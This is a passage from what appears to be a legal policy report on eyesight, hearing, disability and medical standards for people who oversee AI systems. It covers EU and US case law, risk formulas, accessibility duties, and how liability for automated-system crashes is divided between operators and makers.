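The spare-eye argument looks weak on grounds of risk. Even if one lorry driver in 1,000 suddenly lost the sight of the better eye each year, which is probably far too high an estimate, that would be a tenth of the 1% yearly chance of sudden incapacitation that Canadian heart specialists accept in lorry drivers. But the Court only had to decide whether a minimum of 0.1 was clearly outside what legislators may choose, not whether it was the best rule. The driving licence directive adopted by the European Union (2025) keeps the same minimum. The European Council of Optometry and Optics' *Vision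 and eyesight provisions in the updated EU Driving Licences Directive 2025* (2025) confirms that the visual standards did not change in substance, and lists exceptional cases only for drivers of cars and motorcycles.

In *Tartu Vangla*, an Estonian prison officer won his case after being dismissed because his hearing fell below a legal minimum. He had worked at Tartu Prison for almost 15 years when the governor dismissed him in June 2017, and the government had introduced the minimum during his career. Officers could wear glasses for the eyesight test but not a hearing aid for the hearing test, although they could wear one at work. According to Kolk (2022), an Estonian appeal court found that a hearing aid compensates effectively for weaker hearing.

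In its *Judgment in Case C-795/19 Tartu Vangla* (2021), the Court of Justice of the European Union agreed that prison officers need to hear well and that prison safety is a legitimate aim, but it objected to the absolute bar. The court found it inconsistent to allow glasses but not hearing aids. The regulation also did not allow an assessment of whether this officer could do his job, and it prevented the prison from considering reasonable accommodation, which is a change to equipment, duties or conditions that lets a disabled person work without a disproportionate burden on the employer. The prison might have let him use a hearing aid, excused him from tasks that depend on sharp hearing, or moved him to another post.

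Three months later the Court decided the case of VA, a blind juror in Bulgaria. She had studied law, and a criminal court in Sofia had admitted her as a juror, but she took part in no hearings between March 2015 and August 2016, according to Pingen (2022), in *CJEU*. She asked unsuccessfully to move to another judge, then complained of discrimination. The judges argued that the nature of a juror's work justified treating her differently.

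The Court of Justice of the European Union accepted that sight can be a real requirement for a juror, since some cases depend on visual evidence. That could justify excluding VA, who is blind, from particular cases after assessing what she could do, but not from all cases. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *CJEU Case C-824/19 / Judgment* reports that the ruling forbids depriving a blind person of "any possibility" of serving. Ferri (2025), in *Accommodating Disability in the Justice System*, notes the Court's suggestion that material, personal or organisational assistance might have enabled VA to do the work.

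### Why Glatzel lost and the others won

| | Glatzel | Prison officer | Blind juror |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the exclusion | EU legislation | National regulation | A judge's practice |
| Law the Court applied | EU Charter of Fundamental Rights | Employment Equality Directive | The same directive, read with the Charter |
| Evidence about the person | Expert reports in his favour | Almost 15 years in the job | Legal studies, but no chance to serve |
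| Individual assessment | Ruled out for lorry drivers | Ruled out | None |
| Accommodation | No correction could bring the eye to 0.1 | Hearing aid, changed duties or another post | Assistance with the evidence |
| Result | Minimum upheld | Absolute bar unlawful | Total exclusion unlawful |

The applicable law mattered more to these results than the strength of the evidence, since Glatzel had expert reports on his side and still lost. The Employment Equality Directive requires employers to provide reasonable accommodation, and the Court reads its exceptions strictly. Glatzel, however, was challenging EU legislation, so the Court tested that legislation against the Charter and gave legislators wide discretion. It also held that the United Nations disability convention, which treats a refusal of reasonable accommodation as discrimination, was not precise enough to invalidate the eyesight rule.

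Employment law applied to the juror's case only because jury service in Bulgaria is a paid professional activity. Ferri notes that the outcome is less obvious where jury service is a civic duty. That doubt would seldom arise for AI overseers, because they are nearly always employees.

An agency that set its own eyesight or hearing minimum for overseers would therefore be in roughly the same position as the Estonian prison. Article 26(2) of the AI Act would not help it much, because it contains no medical standard. If EU legislators wrote a numerical minimum into the Act itself, a disabled official would face the much harder task that Glatzel faced. This is a good reason to keep such minimums out of EU legislation until there is evidence for them.

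### Standards and direct threats in American law

American law also distinguishes between government safety standards that an employer must follow and those it adopts voluntarily. Under the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) of 1990, an employer that uses a standard which screens out disabled people must show that the standard is job-related and consistent with business necessity, and that reasonable accommodation would not solve the problem. An employer may also exclude somebody who poses a "direct threat", meaning a significant risk to health or safety that accommodation cannot remove or sufficiently reduce. The employer must assess the individual using current medical knowledge or the best available objective evidence, and consider how long the risk would last and how severe, likely and imminent the harm could be.

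*Albertson's v. Kirkingburg* (1999), a US Supreme Court case, concerned Hallie Kirkingburg, a lorry driver with much the same eye condition as Glatzel. He had driven for the grocery chain Albertson's for about two years before a doctor noticed that his left eye did not meet the federal standard. He applied for a waiver under an experimental government programme for experienced drivers, but Albertson's dismissed him and would not take him back after he got it. The Court sided with the company, ruling that an employer could insist on the federal standard without having to prove its value for each driver. The waivers did not change this, because the government had granted them to collect data and had not concluded that the standard was wrong.

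*Bates v. UPS* (2007) concerned a rule at the delivery company UPS that all van drivers had to meet the federal hearing standard, even if their vans were too light for the standard to apply. A federal appeals court held that UPS had to justify this rule itself. The deaf applicants first had to show that they could drive safely. UPS then had to prove that the hearing standard was job-related and necessary, and that no accommodation would do. The court allowed UPS to use the government's standard as evidence, but not as a complete defence. It sent the case back for a new decision, so the judgment does not establish that deaf people drive vans as safely as others.

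A robotaxi company that requires remote assistants to have a driving licence where no law requires one is in a position like UPS's. To justify the requirement, it would need evidence about the assistant's job, not just about driving.

The government has since become more flexible about lorry drivers. In 2022 the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates interstate lorries and buses, created a way for drivers with poor sight in one eye to qualify through an individual medical assessment and, usually, a road test. A driver with Glatzel's eyesight could probably qualify.

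Deaf commercial drivers still need an exemption. The hearing standard requires a driver to perceive a forced whisper from five feet away or pass an electronic test, and has allowed hearing aids since 1971, half a century before *Tartu Vangla*. In an April 2026 notice, FMCSA (2026) exempted 18 people who could not meet the standard. The agency checked each person's driving record and relied on a 2008 evidence review, which found no studies of hearing loss and crashes that looked only at commercial drivers. Studies of private drivers did not support the idea that people with impaired hearing crash more. The review doesn't prove that deaf drivers are safe, but the 1970 standard has no better evidence behind it.

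An exemption does not guarantee a job. *Federal waiver cleared her to drive* (Romero, 2026) reports that a deaf applicant with an exemption is suing the trucking firm Schneider, and says the road test became the obstacle. Applicants also have duties. *Appeals court sides with employer that rejected deaf ambulance driver* (Human Resources Director, 2026) describes a deaf applicant who lost on appeal after breaking off discussions with the employer about accommodation.

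### The risk formula at a desk

The Canadian risk-of-harm formula can show whether a medical limit for drivers makes sense for desk workers. It multiplies the share of time spent on the task (TD), the damage the vehicle can do (V), the yearly chance of sudden incapacitation (SCI) and the chance that incapacitation injures or kills someone else (Ac). Canadian specialists treat a result of 1 in 20,000 a year as acceptable.

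Consider somebody who oversees an AI system that controls machinery, with a colleague on call, under these assumptions:

- The overseer is on duty for six hours a day, so TD is 0.25, as for a lorry driver.
- V is 1, the value for a heavy lorry.
- The system raises an urgent alert once every ten hours, at regular intervals.
- If the overseer collapses, the colleague takes over within two minutes.
- One in ten urgent alerts that nobody answers leads to an injury.

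The chance that an urgent alert falls within those two minutes is 2 in 600, or 0.0033. Multiplying this by one tenth gives an Ac of 0.00033. The highest acceptable chance of incapacitation is then:

0.25 × 1 × SCI × 0.00033 = 0.00005, so SCI = 0.6

An overseer with a 60% chance of a sudden collapse in the next year would pose no more risk to others than the lorry driver with a 1% chance. The acceptable chance of collapse depends heavily on the conditions of the post.

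| Post | Urgent alerts | Time until somebody takes over | Highest acceptable yearly chance of collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits official | None | Next working day | No limit |
| Machinery overseer, colleague on call | Every 10 hours | 2 minutes | 60% |
| Same overseer, working alone | Every 10 hours | 30 minutes | 4% |
| Machinery overseer in a busy post, working alone | Every 30 minutes | 30 minutes | 0.2% |

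If the benefits official in the earlier examples suddenly collapsed, no claimant would be harmed as long as payments continued while a file waited. A collapse could harm claimants if the agency's system automatically stopped payments whenever nobody objected in time, but then the agency should change the system before it screens its staff for epilepsy.

The medical limit for the busy, solitary post is stricter than the one for lorry driving, so a desk job can still justify medical limits. The figures for alerts and injuries are invented, and an employer would need to measure its own. The results also depend on how serious the harm could be. If an accident could do ten times as much damage, V would be 10 and the 60% limit would fall to 6%. The colleague must also be able to notice the collapse. An automatic prompt that passes to the colleague when nobody responds would help more than listing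 the colleague on a rota.

The formula covers only sudden incapacitation. Other driving standards need a direct comparison with the work:

| Driving standard | Review with no urgent decisions | Time-critical post |
|---|---|---|
| Seizure-free periods and heart limits | No basis | Depends on how fast somebody else can take over |
| "Spare eye" | No basis | Weak basis if a colleague can take over |
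| Wide field of vision | No basis for work on one screen | Possible basis if the displays cannot be moved closer together |
| Sharpness of sight | Ability to read the file, with magnification or a screen reader | Ability to read the display in time, with any aid |
| Hearing | No basis unless the task involves sound | Ability to notice an alarm, which could flash or vibrate |
| Use of limbs | No basis if the controls suit the person | Ability to work a stop control, which the employer can adapt |
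| Control of sleep disorders | Reason for support if drowsiness affects the work | Strong basis |

The EU directive already takes this approach to some conditions. It sets no numerical hearing minimum for lorry drivers. Medical authorities give an opinion on each driver with impaired hearing, and they must consider in particular how well the driver can compensate for the hearing loss. So the annex that barred Glatzel from driving lorries, regardless of what his experts found, would allow an individual decision about a deaf driver.

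### Speed, colour and diagnosis

A time limit on a test can exclude people who would do the job well. The ADA requires employers to choose tests that measure the relevant skill rather than impaired senses, hand movement or speech, unless the test is meant to measure those abilities. If an official with dyslexia needs four minutes to read a claim that colleagues read in two and a half, a timed test mostly measures that difference, not who is better at recognising a wrongly flagged claim.

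But speed may be part of the job, and an untimed test would not predict how well the official copes with 200 files a day. The agency could allow the official four minutes per file both in the test and at work, which would cut the daily caseload from 200 to 120. Whether that is a disproportionate burden depends on the agency's size and resources. Giving extra time only in the test would be the worst arrangement, because the official would pass and then have to work under conditions they had not been tested in.

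In time-critical posts, the response time limit should depend on how long a response can safely be delayed. If a machine can wait safely for 90 seconds, an assistant who answers in 40 seconds is fast enough, and one who answers in 15 should not get a higher mark for speed.

Colour-vision screening has a similar problem. About one in 12 men and one in 200 women of northern European descent have some red-green colour deficiency, so a strict test would exclude far more men than women. The EU directive does not list colour vision among the functions an eyesight examination must cover, but American lorry drivers must be able to recognise the colours of traffic signals. Waymo tests its remote assistants' colour vision, which is reasonable if they may have to tell a car whether a light is red. Many people with a mild deficiency can still recognise a red light, so pictures of real traffic lights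 on the assistants' own screens would be a fairer test than standard colour plates. A company that certifies assistants for each type of request, as California requires, could also let those who fail the test handle requests that don't depend on colour.

In offices, the colours are usually a design choice. The recruitment tool in the British regulator's case study marked candidates red, amber or green. Adding the words "low", "medium" and "high" would take almost no work, and recruiters would then not need normal colour vision to use the tool.

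Neurodivergence, a broad term that includes autism, dyslexia and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), presents a harder problem because the diagnosis may be related to what the job requires. On average, people with ADHD have more lapses of attention in long, monotonous tests, but an average is a poor basis for rejecting an individual. If people with a certain diagnosis scored half a standard deviation lower on sustained attention than everyone else, with the same spread of scores, about 31% of them would still do better than the average person without it. An employer that measures how many seeded errors each overseer catches over several hours does not need to guess from the diagnosis. The selection process can also exclude people for reasons unrelated to oversight. An autistic applicant might do badly in a group interview but be excellent at checking a fraud score against a file.

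Psychiatric conditions vary over time, so a history of illness is weak evidence of present fitness. Under the EU directive, drivers cannot get a car licence if they have a severe mental impairment, or a personality impairment "leading to seriously impaired judgment, behaviour or adaptability", unless a medical opinion supports the application. The second category is better drafted than a list of diagnoses because it depends on how the impairment affects the person. An employer could likewise act on signs such as a sudden rise in missed errors, while allowing for other causes, such as a heavier caseload or an update to the AI system.

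Asking all overseers about their mental health would be hard to defend. Under the ADA, an American employer generally cannot ask medical questions before making a job offer, and can ask existing employees about their health only when the questions are job-related and consistent with business necessity.

### Whose job is it to make the screen accessible?

A blind official may be able to judge a claim well but be unable to use the fraud tool because its risk factors appear only in a chart. The provider's design creates this obstacle, and the agency may be unable to remove it. Article 16 of the EU AI Act addresses this by requiring providers of high-risk systems to meet the accessibility requirements of Directives 2016/2102 (public-sector websites and apps) and 2019/882 (certain products and services).

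It is unclear whether this duty covers the software overseers use, which is often internal, because those directives mainly protect the public and consumers. Article 16 could be read as extending their requirements to every high-risk system, or as only repeating duties that already applied. Under the narrower reading, a private bank's internal lending tool might not be covered. The wider reading makes more sense, since the narrower one would add little to existing law. The duty will take effect with the others for high-risk systems, in December 2027 at the earliest.

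Whether the software is accessible can also affect what counts as reasonable accommodation. If the tool works with a screen reader, the agency may need to provide a software licence and a few days of training to accommodate a blind official. If it does not, the agency might have to pay an assistant to read out every chart, and could more easily argue that the burden is disproportionate. Agencies can avoid much of this burden by asking for accessible oversight screens when they buy a system and having disabled staff try them before signing the contract.

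The control that stops the AI system should be accessible. For example, an overseer who uses a keyboard instead of a mouse should not have to press Tab 40 times to reach it.

### The case for firm standards

Bot (2013), in *Opinion of Advocate General Bot delivered on 18 July 2013*, advised the Court in Glatzel's case and defended the eyesight minimum as a preventive measure. Bot made the usual points about long hours and large vehicles, but also argued that experts are best placed to set the threshold and noted that legislators can revise it as the science improves.

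Individual assessment also has weaknesses. It may never produce good evidence of how a person would respond to a rare emergency. A driver who controls a lorry well still can't safely demonstrate what they would do if one eye failed at 80 kilometres an hour. Examiners also disagree, as eye specialists did about the same patients' results, and an employer that is short of staff may press a doctor to approve somebody. A published limit treats everyone alike and is harder to negotiate away.

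These arguments are strongest where a mistake could kill people and somebody has shown that the capacity affects the risk. A firm limit on the chance of sudden collapse would be defensible for an overseer working alone in a busy control room. The argument from scientific uncertainty is much less convincing for new jobs such as AI oversight, where nearly everything about fitness is uncertain. If uncertainty were enough, an employer could exclude almost anyone. Even Bot pointed to the expert group's warning that standards should not keep people from driving "without good cause".

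### When strict rules make people hide illness

A medical standard works only if the authority finds out about the illness. Pilots have a strong reason to hide one, because a diagnosis can ground them and end their income. In a survey of 3,765 American pilots that William Hoffman and colleagues published in 2022, 56% said they had at some time avoided healthcare for fear of losing their medical certificate, and about 27% said they had withheld or misrepresented information on a medical questionnaire. Pilots with strong views about the system may have been more likely to respond, so the true shares could be lower, but even half those figures would be a serious problem.

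In March 2015, a Germanwings co-pilot who had hidden a mental illness from his employer deliberately flew an airliner into a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. French investigators concluded that he had probably feared losing his right to fly, and that none of the doctors who had treated him had alerted the authorities. Supporters of firm standards are right that a man this ill should not have been flying, but the existing standard already excluded him and failed because he concealed his condition.

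A rule that removes overseers who disclose depression can create more risk than one that lets them keep working during treatment. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 overseers develop depression, and that each untreated person adds three units of risk at work while each treated person adds one. Under the strict rule, 30 disclose their illness and lose their posts, while 70 hide it and go untreated, adding 210 units. Under the other rule, 80 disclose and are treated while 20 hide it, adding 80 + 60 = 140 units. The strict rule would be safer only if at least 54 of the 100 disclosed their illness, though it would look better if treatment did little to reduce the risk. Before adopting such a rule, an employer should at least estimate how many people will hide their illness because of it.

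The medical warnings to drivers in Ontario had a similar cost, since patients visited their doctors less often afterwards.

### Approval with conditions

Regulators can often reduce the risk without excluding the person. American reactor operators with a health problem that might suddenly incapacitate them can receive a "no solo" condition, which allows them to work only when another qualified person is present to take over. This condition changes the same factor in the formula that raised the machinery overseer's limit from 4% to 60%.

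Since 2010, the US Federal Aviation Administration has allowed some pilots who take certain antidepressants to fly under a special medical certificate, after a period of stability and with continued monitoring. This gives pilots with depression a reason to seek treatment, though a long wait for approval can still tempt them to hide the illness.

Rules often set specific requirements for drivers with disabilities or medical conditions. The European Union allows people with moderate or severe sleep apnoea, which interrupts breathing at night and causes sleepiness by day, to drive if they control it and comply with treatment. Car drivers need a medical review at least every three years, and lorry drivers every year. Lorry drivers on insulin can qualify if they have had no severe episode of low blood sugar in the past 12 months, recognise the warning signs, and check their blood sugar at least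 twice a day. The US Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration gives deaf drivers a two-year exemption, during which they must report any crash within seven days and may not carry bus passengers between states. The agency can revoke the exemption if safety suffers.

An employer could write similar conditions for overseers. Somebody with epilepsy might oversee machinery as long as a second person is on duty. Somebody recovering from depression might return to routine files first and take on the most distressing cases later. The manager who draws up the rota needs to know what conditions apply to the person's work, but usually not the diagnosis.

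Adding a second person to every night shift could double the staffing of a small control room, and a court might accept that as a disproportionate burden on the employer. The employer may then have to offer the worker another job. In a 2022 case about a Belgian railway worker with a heart condition, the EU's Court of Justice held that reasonable accommodation can include a move to a vacant post for which the worker is competent, capable and available. An agency that could not let an overseer with uncontrolled seizures work alone at night might still be able to offer that person a daytime post reviewing fraud flags, where a seizure would not put claimants at risk.

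## Do qualification rules shift liability onto the overseer?

A qualification helps an employer decide who may oversee an AI system. If the system later harms somebody, the qualification can also become evidence about who should pay. The employer may argue that it put a trained person in charge and that this person failed.

Courts have long dealt with the mistakes of qualified drivers, doctors and pilots, but there seems to be no reported case in which a court decided who was liable based on a certificate for AI oversight. Predictions about the liability of certified overseers therefore rest on cases about other jobs.

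### How a certificate can move responsibility

A qualification can raise the standard by which a court judges its holder. In negligence cases, courts compare a person's conduct with what a reasonable person would have done or, for professional work, what a reasonably competent member of the profession would have done. If AI oversight became a profession, a court might find a certified benefits official negligent for failing to notice that an AI system's flag was wrong, but excuse an ordinary clerk for the same mistake.

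Having no qualification is a poor defence, though. In *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), the English Court of Appeal held a learner driver to the same standard as a competent, experienced driver. A professional standard can also protect an overseer, because a mistake that most competent colleagues would make is hard to call negligent. In the mammography study, wrong AI suggestions misled even very experienced radiologists.

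The certificate may also show that the employer took care. Under section 831 of the German Civil Code, an employer is liable for harm its workers unlawfully cause, unless it chose and supervised them with due care. A German bank would find it easier to prove that care if its overseers were certified. In England and the United States, an employer is generally liable for its employees' negligence at work however well it trained them, so a certificate helps only against a separate claim that the employer itself was careless.

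Where courts divide damages by fault, any share they assign to the overseer reduces what the system's maker pays. The maker can blame the overseer more convincingly if its instructions call for qualified overseers. In criminal cases, prosecutors can use a signed training record to show that the overseer knew the danger.

Employed overseers rarely pay damages themselves, but an employer can sometimes recover the money from them. In *Lister v Romford Ice* (1957), a lorry driver had injured a colleague, and the House of Lords let their employer recover from him the compensation it owed. British insurers later agreed not to use this power except in cases of collusion or wilful misconduct, and German courts limit what an employer can recover according to the worker's degree of fault. An overseer is more likely to lose a job or a certificate or, in the worst cases, face prosecution.

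### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this worry in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that when an automated system fails, the person nearest the failure can absorb the blame in much the same way, even if they had little control, and that this protects the technology instead of the person.

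Elish's main examples are the Three Mile Island reactor accident of 1979 and the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009. At Three Mile Island, a valve stuck open and cooling water escaped. A light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, but the operators thought it meant the valve was shut. On the Air France flight, ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the confused pilots stalled the aircraft, killing all 228 people on board. In both cases, Elish argued, public accounts focused on the crew's errors and paid too little attention to the design of the systems they were operating.

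The reactor operators held federal licences and the pilots held type ratings, but both groups were blamed despite these strict qualifications. They had also made real mistakes, so it is difficult to say how much blame would have been fair. Elish's case studies show that the pattern can occur, but not how common it is.

Testing the idea on a particular accident requires asking what the overseer could have done, how much blame they received, and whether the company paid less as a result.

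### The test driver in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona, with her bicycle. Rafaela Vasquez was alone at the wheel. Authorities said she had been streaming a television show on her phone. Her lawyers said she was looking at a work messaging program while the show played on another phone, according to Newsday (2023).

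Uber's procedures required operators to watch the road, hover with their hands above the wheel and a foot above the brake, and take over in an emergency. The NTSB reconstructed what the car did in the meantime:

- Its sensors first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact.
- The software kept changing its mind about whether she was a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. It discarded her earlier movements each time, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path.
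- With 1.2 seconds left, it recognised an emergency. It then held back the brakes for one second, as Uber had designed it to do because of concerns about false alarms, and did not alert Vasquez.
- The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, when the car was less than four metres away.

Nobody could have responded to that alert in time, but an attentive driver would not have needed it. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was about 74 metres away and travelling at 45 miles per hour. A driver who took 1.5 seconds to react would have covered 30 metres before braking, and then stopped in about 22 more with the braking that investigators thought possible on that road. A driver who noticed Herzberg at least 2.6 seconds before impact could therefore have stopped in time, although darkness would have made her harder to see. Vasquez had more control than the crumple zone metaphor suggests, but Uber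 had built a system that relied on one person's attention.

The NTSB blamed both Vasquez and Uber. It gave the probable cause as Vasquez's failure to monitor the road because her phone distracted her. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of its operators, and lack of measures against their complacency as contributing factors.

The criminal case was more one-sided. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber, but in 2020 they charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Her lawyer argued that Uber should share the blame because it had put her in the car without a second employee, and the prosecutor replied that she "had one job and one job only".

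Uber quickly settled with Herzberg's family, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, so no civil court divided the fault. The test driver, Vasquez, was convicted and the company was not. It is less clear whether blaming Vasquez protected Uber. Uber still paid the settlement, and Arizona's governor barred it from further testing. Prosecutors had already declined to charge the company when she pleaded guilty, so her plea cannot explain that decision.

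The procedures made it easier to blame the operator. When a rule specifies where an operator's hands and foot must be, there is little doubt about whether they followed it. A certificate stating that its holder can recognise automation bias might also make an AI overseer easier to blame.

### The jury in Miami

In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He dropped his phone, bent to look for it, and drove through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour. The car hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring Dillon Angulo. The resulting case produced the first federal jury verdict on a fatal Autopilot crash, according to Insurance Journal (2026).

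In August 2025 the jury set compensatory damages at $129 million and found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. Tesla's share was about $42.6 million, plus $200 million in punitive damages. McGee will not pay his share of the award because he had already settled with the victims and was not a defendant (The Express Tribune, *Florida jury orders Tesla to pay $243m in 2019 autopilot crash*, 2025).

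Every ten percentage points of fault that the jury assigned to McGee instead of Tesla saved the company $12.9 million in compensatory damages. His share of the fault could also reduce the punitive damages. Florida's attorney general wants the appeals court to throw out the judgment or, failing that, limit the punitive award to three times compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The $200 million punitive award is about 1.6 times the full $129 million in compensatory damages, which is within that limit, but 4.7 times Tesla's part. If the court used Tesla's part, the limit would be about $128 million.

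Even so, Tesla did not escape liability by blaming the driver. The victims' lawyers argued that Tesla should have stopped drivers from using Autopilot on unsuitable roads, used a camera to check that they were paying attention, and made the car brake for hazards outside its lane. These arguments concern the maker's duty to design for a supervisor who will sometimes be distracted, a duty that would remain however well qualified the driver was.

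Four business groups defend Tesla in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit* (2026). They argue that these features were not standard in 2019, that drivers knew they had to stay alert, and that no car of the time would have prevented the crash. They also point out that McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's assistance. That makes him a poor example of someone who took the blame without having control.

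Drivers are in a worse legal position when they are the ones injured. Most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the driver, and in most American states a driver who was 67% at fault would recover nothing from the maker, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). Tesla could therefore owe $243 million or nothing for the same defect and the same division of fault, depending on who was injured. An overseer injured by a machine they were supervising could likewise recover nothing if found mostly at fault.

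The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce still listed Tesla's appeal as pending in August, and no ruling appears to have followed. In September, Tesla settled a case about a crash with a fire truck just before a jury could consider it (Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Its Autopilot Fire Truck Case* (2026)), so there is still little evidence of how juries usually divide fault.

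### Whom do people blame?

Unlike real trials, experiments can vary one detail of an accident at a time. Awad and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, had people judge fatal crashes of cars that a human and a machine controlled together. Participants put more blame on whichever one made an error, but when both did, they blamed the machine less. This matters for AI oversight because most oversight failures involve two errors, one by the system and one by the person who does not catch it.

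Beckers and colleagues (2022) tested a claim closer to Elish's in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid*. Participants recognised that automation had made the driver less able to avoid the crash, but still put most of the blame on the driver.

An AI system's output can also become evidence against a person who disagrees with it. In a 2025 experiment by Bernstein and colleagues, mock jurors considered a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. Nearly three quarters sided with the patient if an AI tool had detected the bleed, compared with just over half if the radiologist had not used AI. Tobia and colleagues (2021) asked 2,000 American adults about doctors whose treatment had harmed a patient. When the AI had recommended standard care, doctors who followed its advice faced less risk of liability than doctors who rejected it.

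The participants in these experiments all read short descriptions, whereas real jurors hear days of evidence and have to agree with one another. None of the experiments varied whether the human was certified, so the idea that a certificate increases blame is still a guess. Researchers could test it fairly cheaply by giving mock jurors the same case with and without the certificate.

### Laws that put responsibility on companies

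Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 separates qualification from blame. It creates the role of "user-in-charge", a person who sits where they could control a self-driving car while an authorised feature drives it. That person commits no offence if the car speeds or drives dangerously. A company, usually the manufacturer or software developer, answers to the regulator for how the car drives.

The user-in-charge must still be licensed and fit to drive, and must take over if the car signals them to. Anyone who does not take over within the time allowed loses the immunity. The immunity applies only in cars authorised as self-driving, so it does not protect a driver who supervises an assistance system such as Autopilot. The government plans to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

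AI overseers could not simply receive the same immunity as a user-in-charge, who does not have to watch the road. The benefits official's job is to watch for wrong flags, and complete immunity would weaken one reason to do it carefully. Legislators could instead protect overseers who make honest mistakes and leave those who neglect the job liable.

California also directs some enforcement at companies. Its police can now give a manufacturer a "notice of noncompliance" when one of the company's cars breaks a traffic law. The 2024 statute that created the notices starts them in July 2026, although a State Assembly briefing gives January. The company must pass the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer thinks the car was dangerous. If a remote assistant's wrong answer sent a car past a school bus, as happened in Texas, the notice would go to the company.

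However, the notice carries no specified penalty, and the same briefing found it unclear what the DMV would do with one. A human driver who commits the same offence pays a fine and can eventually lose their licence. The California DMV can restrict a company's fleet size, location or speed when safety requires it. These restrictions could harm the company far more than a fine, but a notice does not automatically lead to them.

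### Europe's new product liability law

The revised EU Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Injured people must prove that a defect in the product caused their harm, but not that the maker was careless. Bauer (2026) notes in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* that the directive also gives them rights to evidence, and lets courts presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

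Article 13 is the most important provision for overseers. If a defect and someone else's mistake together cause the harm, the maker still owes the injured person full compensation. A maker sued by a pedestrian could not reduce the compensation by 67% because a supervisor was looking at a phone. It might later seek a contribution from the supervisor under national law. A court can still reduce compensation if the injured person was at fault.

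But the directive covers only certain kinds of harm, mainly death, injury, and damage to property or data. People whose only loss is a job, a loan or a benefit payment cannot claim compensation under it, so it does not apply to many of the decisions that AI overseers review.

The proposed AI Liability Directive was meant to help claimants in fault-based cases. If a deployer had failed to monitor a high-risk system as instructed, courts could have presumed that this failure was linked to the system's harmful output. The European Commission dropped the proposal from its work programme in February 2025 and has not replaced it. This may have limited effect on the benefits official, because the proposal's preamble excluded harm from human decisions that AI had only informed.

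### One crash under three laws

Suppose a car's self-driving feature fails to brake and a pedestrian suffers harm valued at 1 million in the local currency. The person at the wheel was not watching. Where liability depends on fault, a court finds that person 67% responsible and the maker 33%. The person has 100,000 in insurance coverage and no other money.

| | Florida, as in the Tesla case | Britain, if the car was authorised to drive itself | EU, if the pedestrian proves a defect |
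|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays the pedestrian | Maker pays 330,000, and the supervisor owes 670,000 | The car's insurer pays 1 million | Maker pays 1 million |
| What the pedestrian receives | 430,000 | 1 million | 1 million |
| Who may have to pay later | Nobody else | Maker, if the insurer claims against it | Supervisor, if national law lets the maker claim a contribution |
| Can prosecutors charge the supervisor? | Yes | Not for the car's driving, unless they failed to take over when required | Depends on national law |

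The table leaves out punitive damages, which made up most of the damages against Tesla. In the EU, the pedestrian could usually also claim from the car's compulsory insurance. The British result follows from a 2018 law that makes insurers pay for crashes that self-driving cars cause. British law would treat the supervisor as an ordinary driver if the car were not authorised.

Liability would work very differently for the benefits official. If the official lets a wrong flag stand and a claimant loses three months of payments, the claimant normally appeals and the agency repays the money. The provider pays nothing unless its contract with the agency requires it to. In Germany, the state is liable for further losses that its officials wrongfully cause, and it can recover the money from an official only if the official acted intentionally or with gross negligence. A certificate could therefore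 increase the official's risk of having to reimburse the state, because an official who ignored a danger covered in training is easier to accuse of gross negligence.

The EU AI Act does not fine overseers personally. Once its high-risk duties apply, a company that fails to assign competent overseers could be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Each member state decides whether public authorities can be fined.

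AI agents will make it harder to decide who was at fault. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that the Act assumes clearly defined roles, while an agent's behaviour may depend on a model provider, a system provider and a deployer that know different things. An injured person may find the employee who approved the agent's action easiest to identify, but has good reason to sue somebody with more money.

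### A model of promises to pay

Bauer offers a formal model of how large one kind of company penalty should be, the sum a firm promises to pay its client if AI-assisted work goes wrong. The model does not cover fines on overseers.

Bauer considers a client who pays a firm to have capable people oversee an AI system but cannot tell whether those people would catch an error. Training records are weak evidence that they would. Bauer cites a study of 40 clinicians in which automation bias caused 45.5% of the errors they made with AI help. The firm's promise to pay a large sum when an error gets through is more convincing, because a firm without capable overseers would have to pay too often.

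The promise must exceed the value of the work, since the client will not always be able to prove an error. The smallest multiple that works is:

**m = 1 ÷ [θ × (1 − s)]**

Here θ is the basic chance of proving an error, and s is the fraction by which that chance falls because the people checking the work rely on the same AI model that produced it. If θ is 0.85 and s is 0.3, the firm must promise 1 ÷ (0.85 × 0.7), or about 1.68 times the value of the work.

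Courts may not enforce such a large payment. English courts can enforce a payment above the actual loss if it protects a legitimate interest and is not out of all proportion to it. Bauer assumes they would accept reliable human oversight as such an interest only where the promise could distinguish good firms from bad ones. Expectations then become self-fulfilling. If firms and clients expect courts to enforce only the actual loss, no promise is large enough to tell good firms from bad ones, so courts find no legitimate interest to protect.

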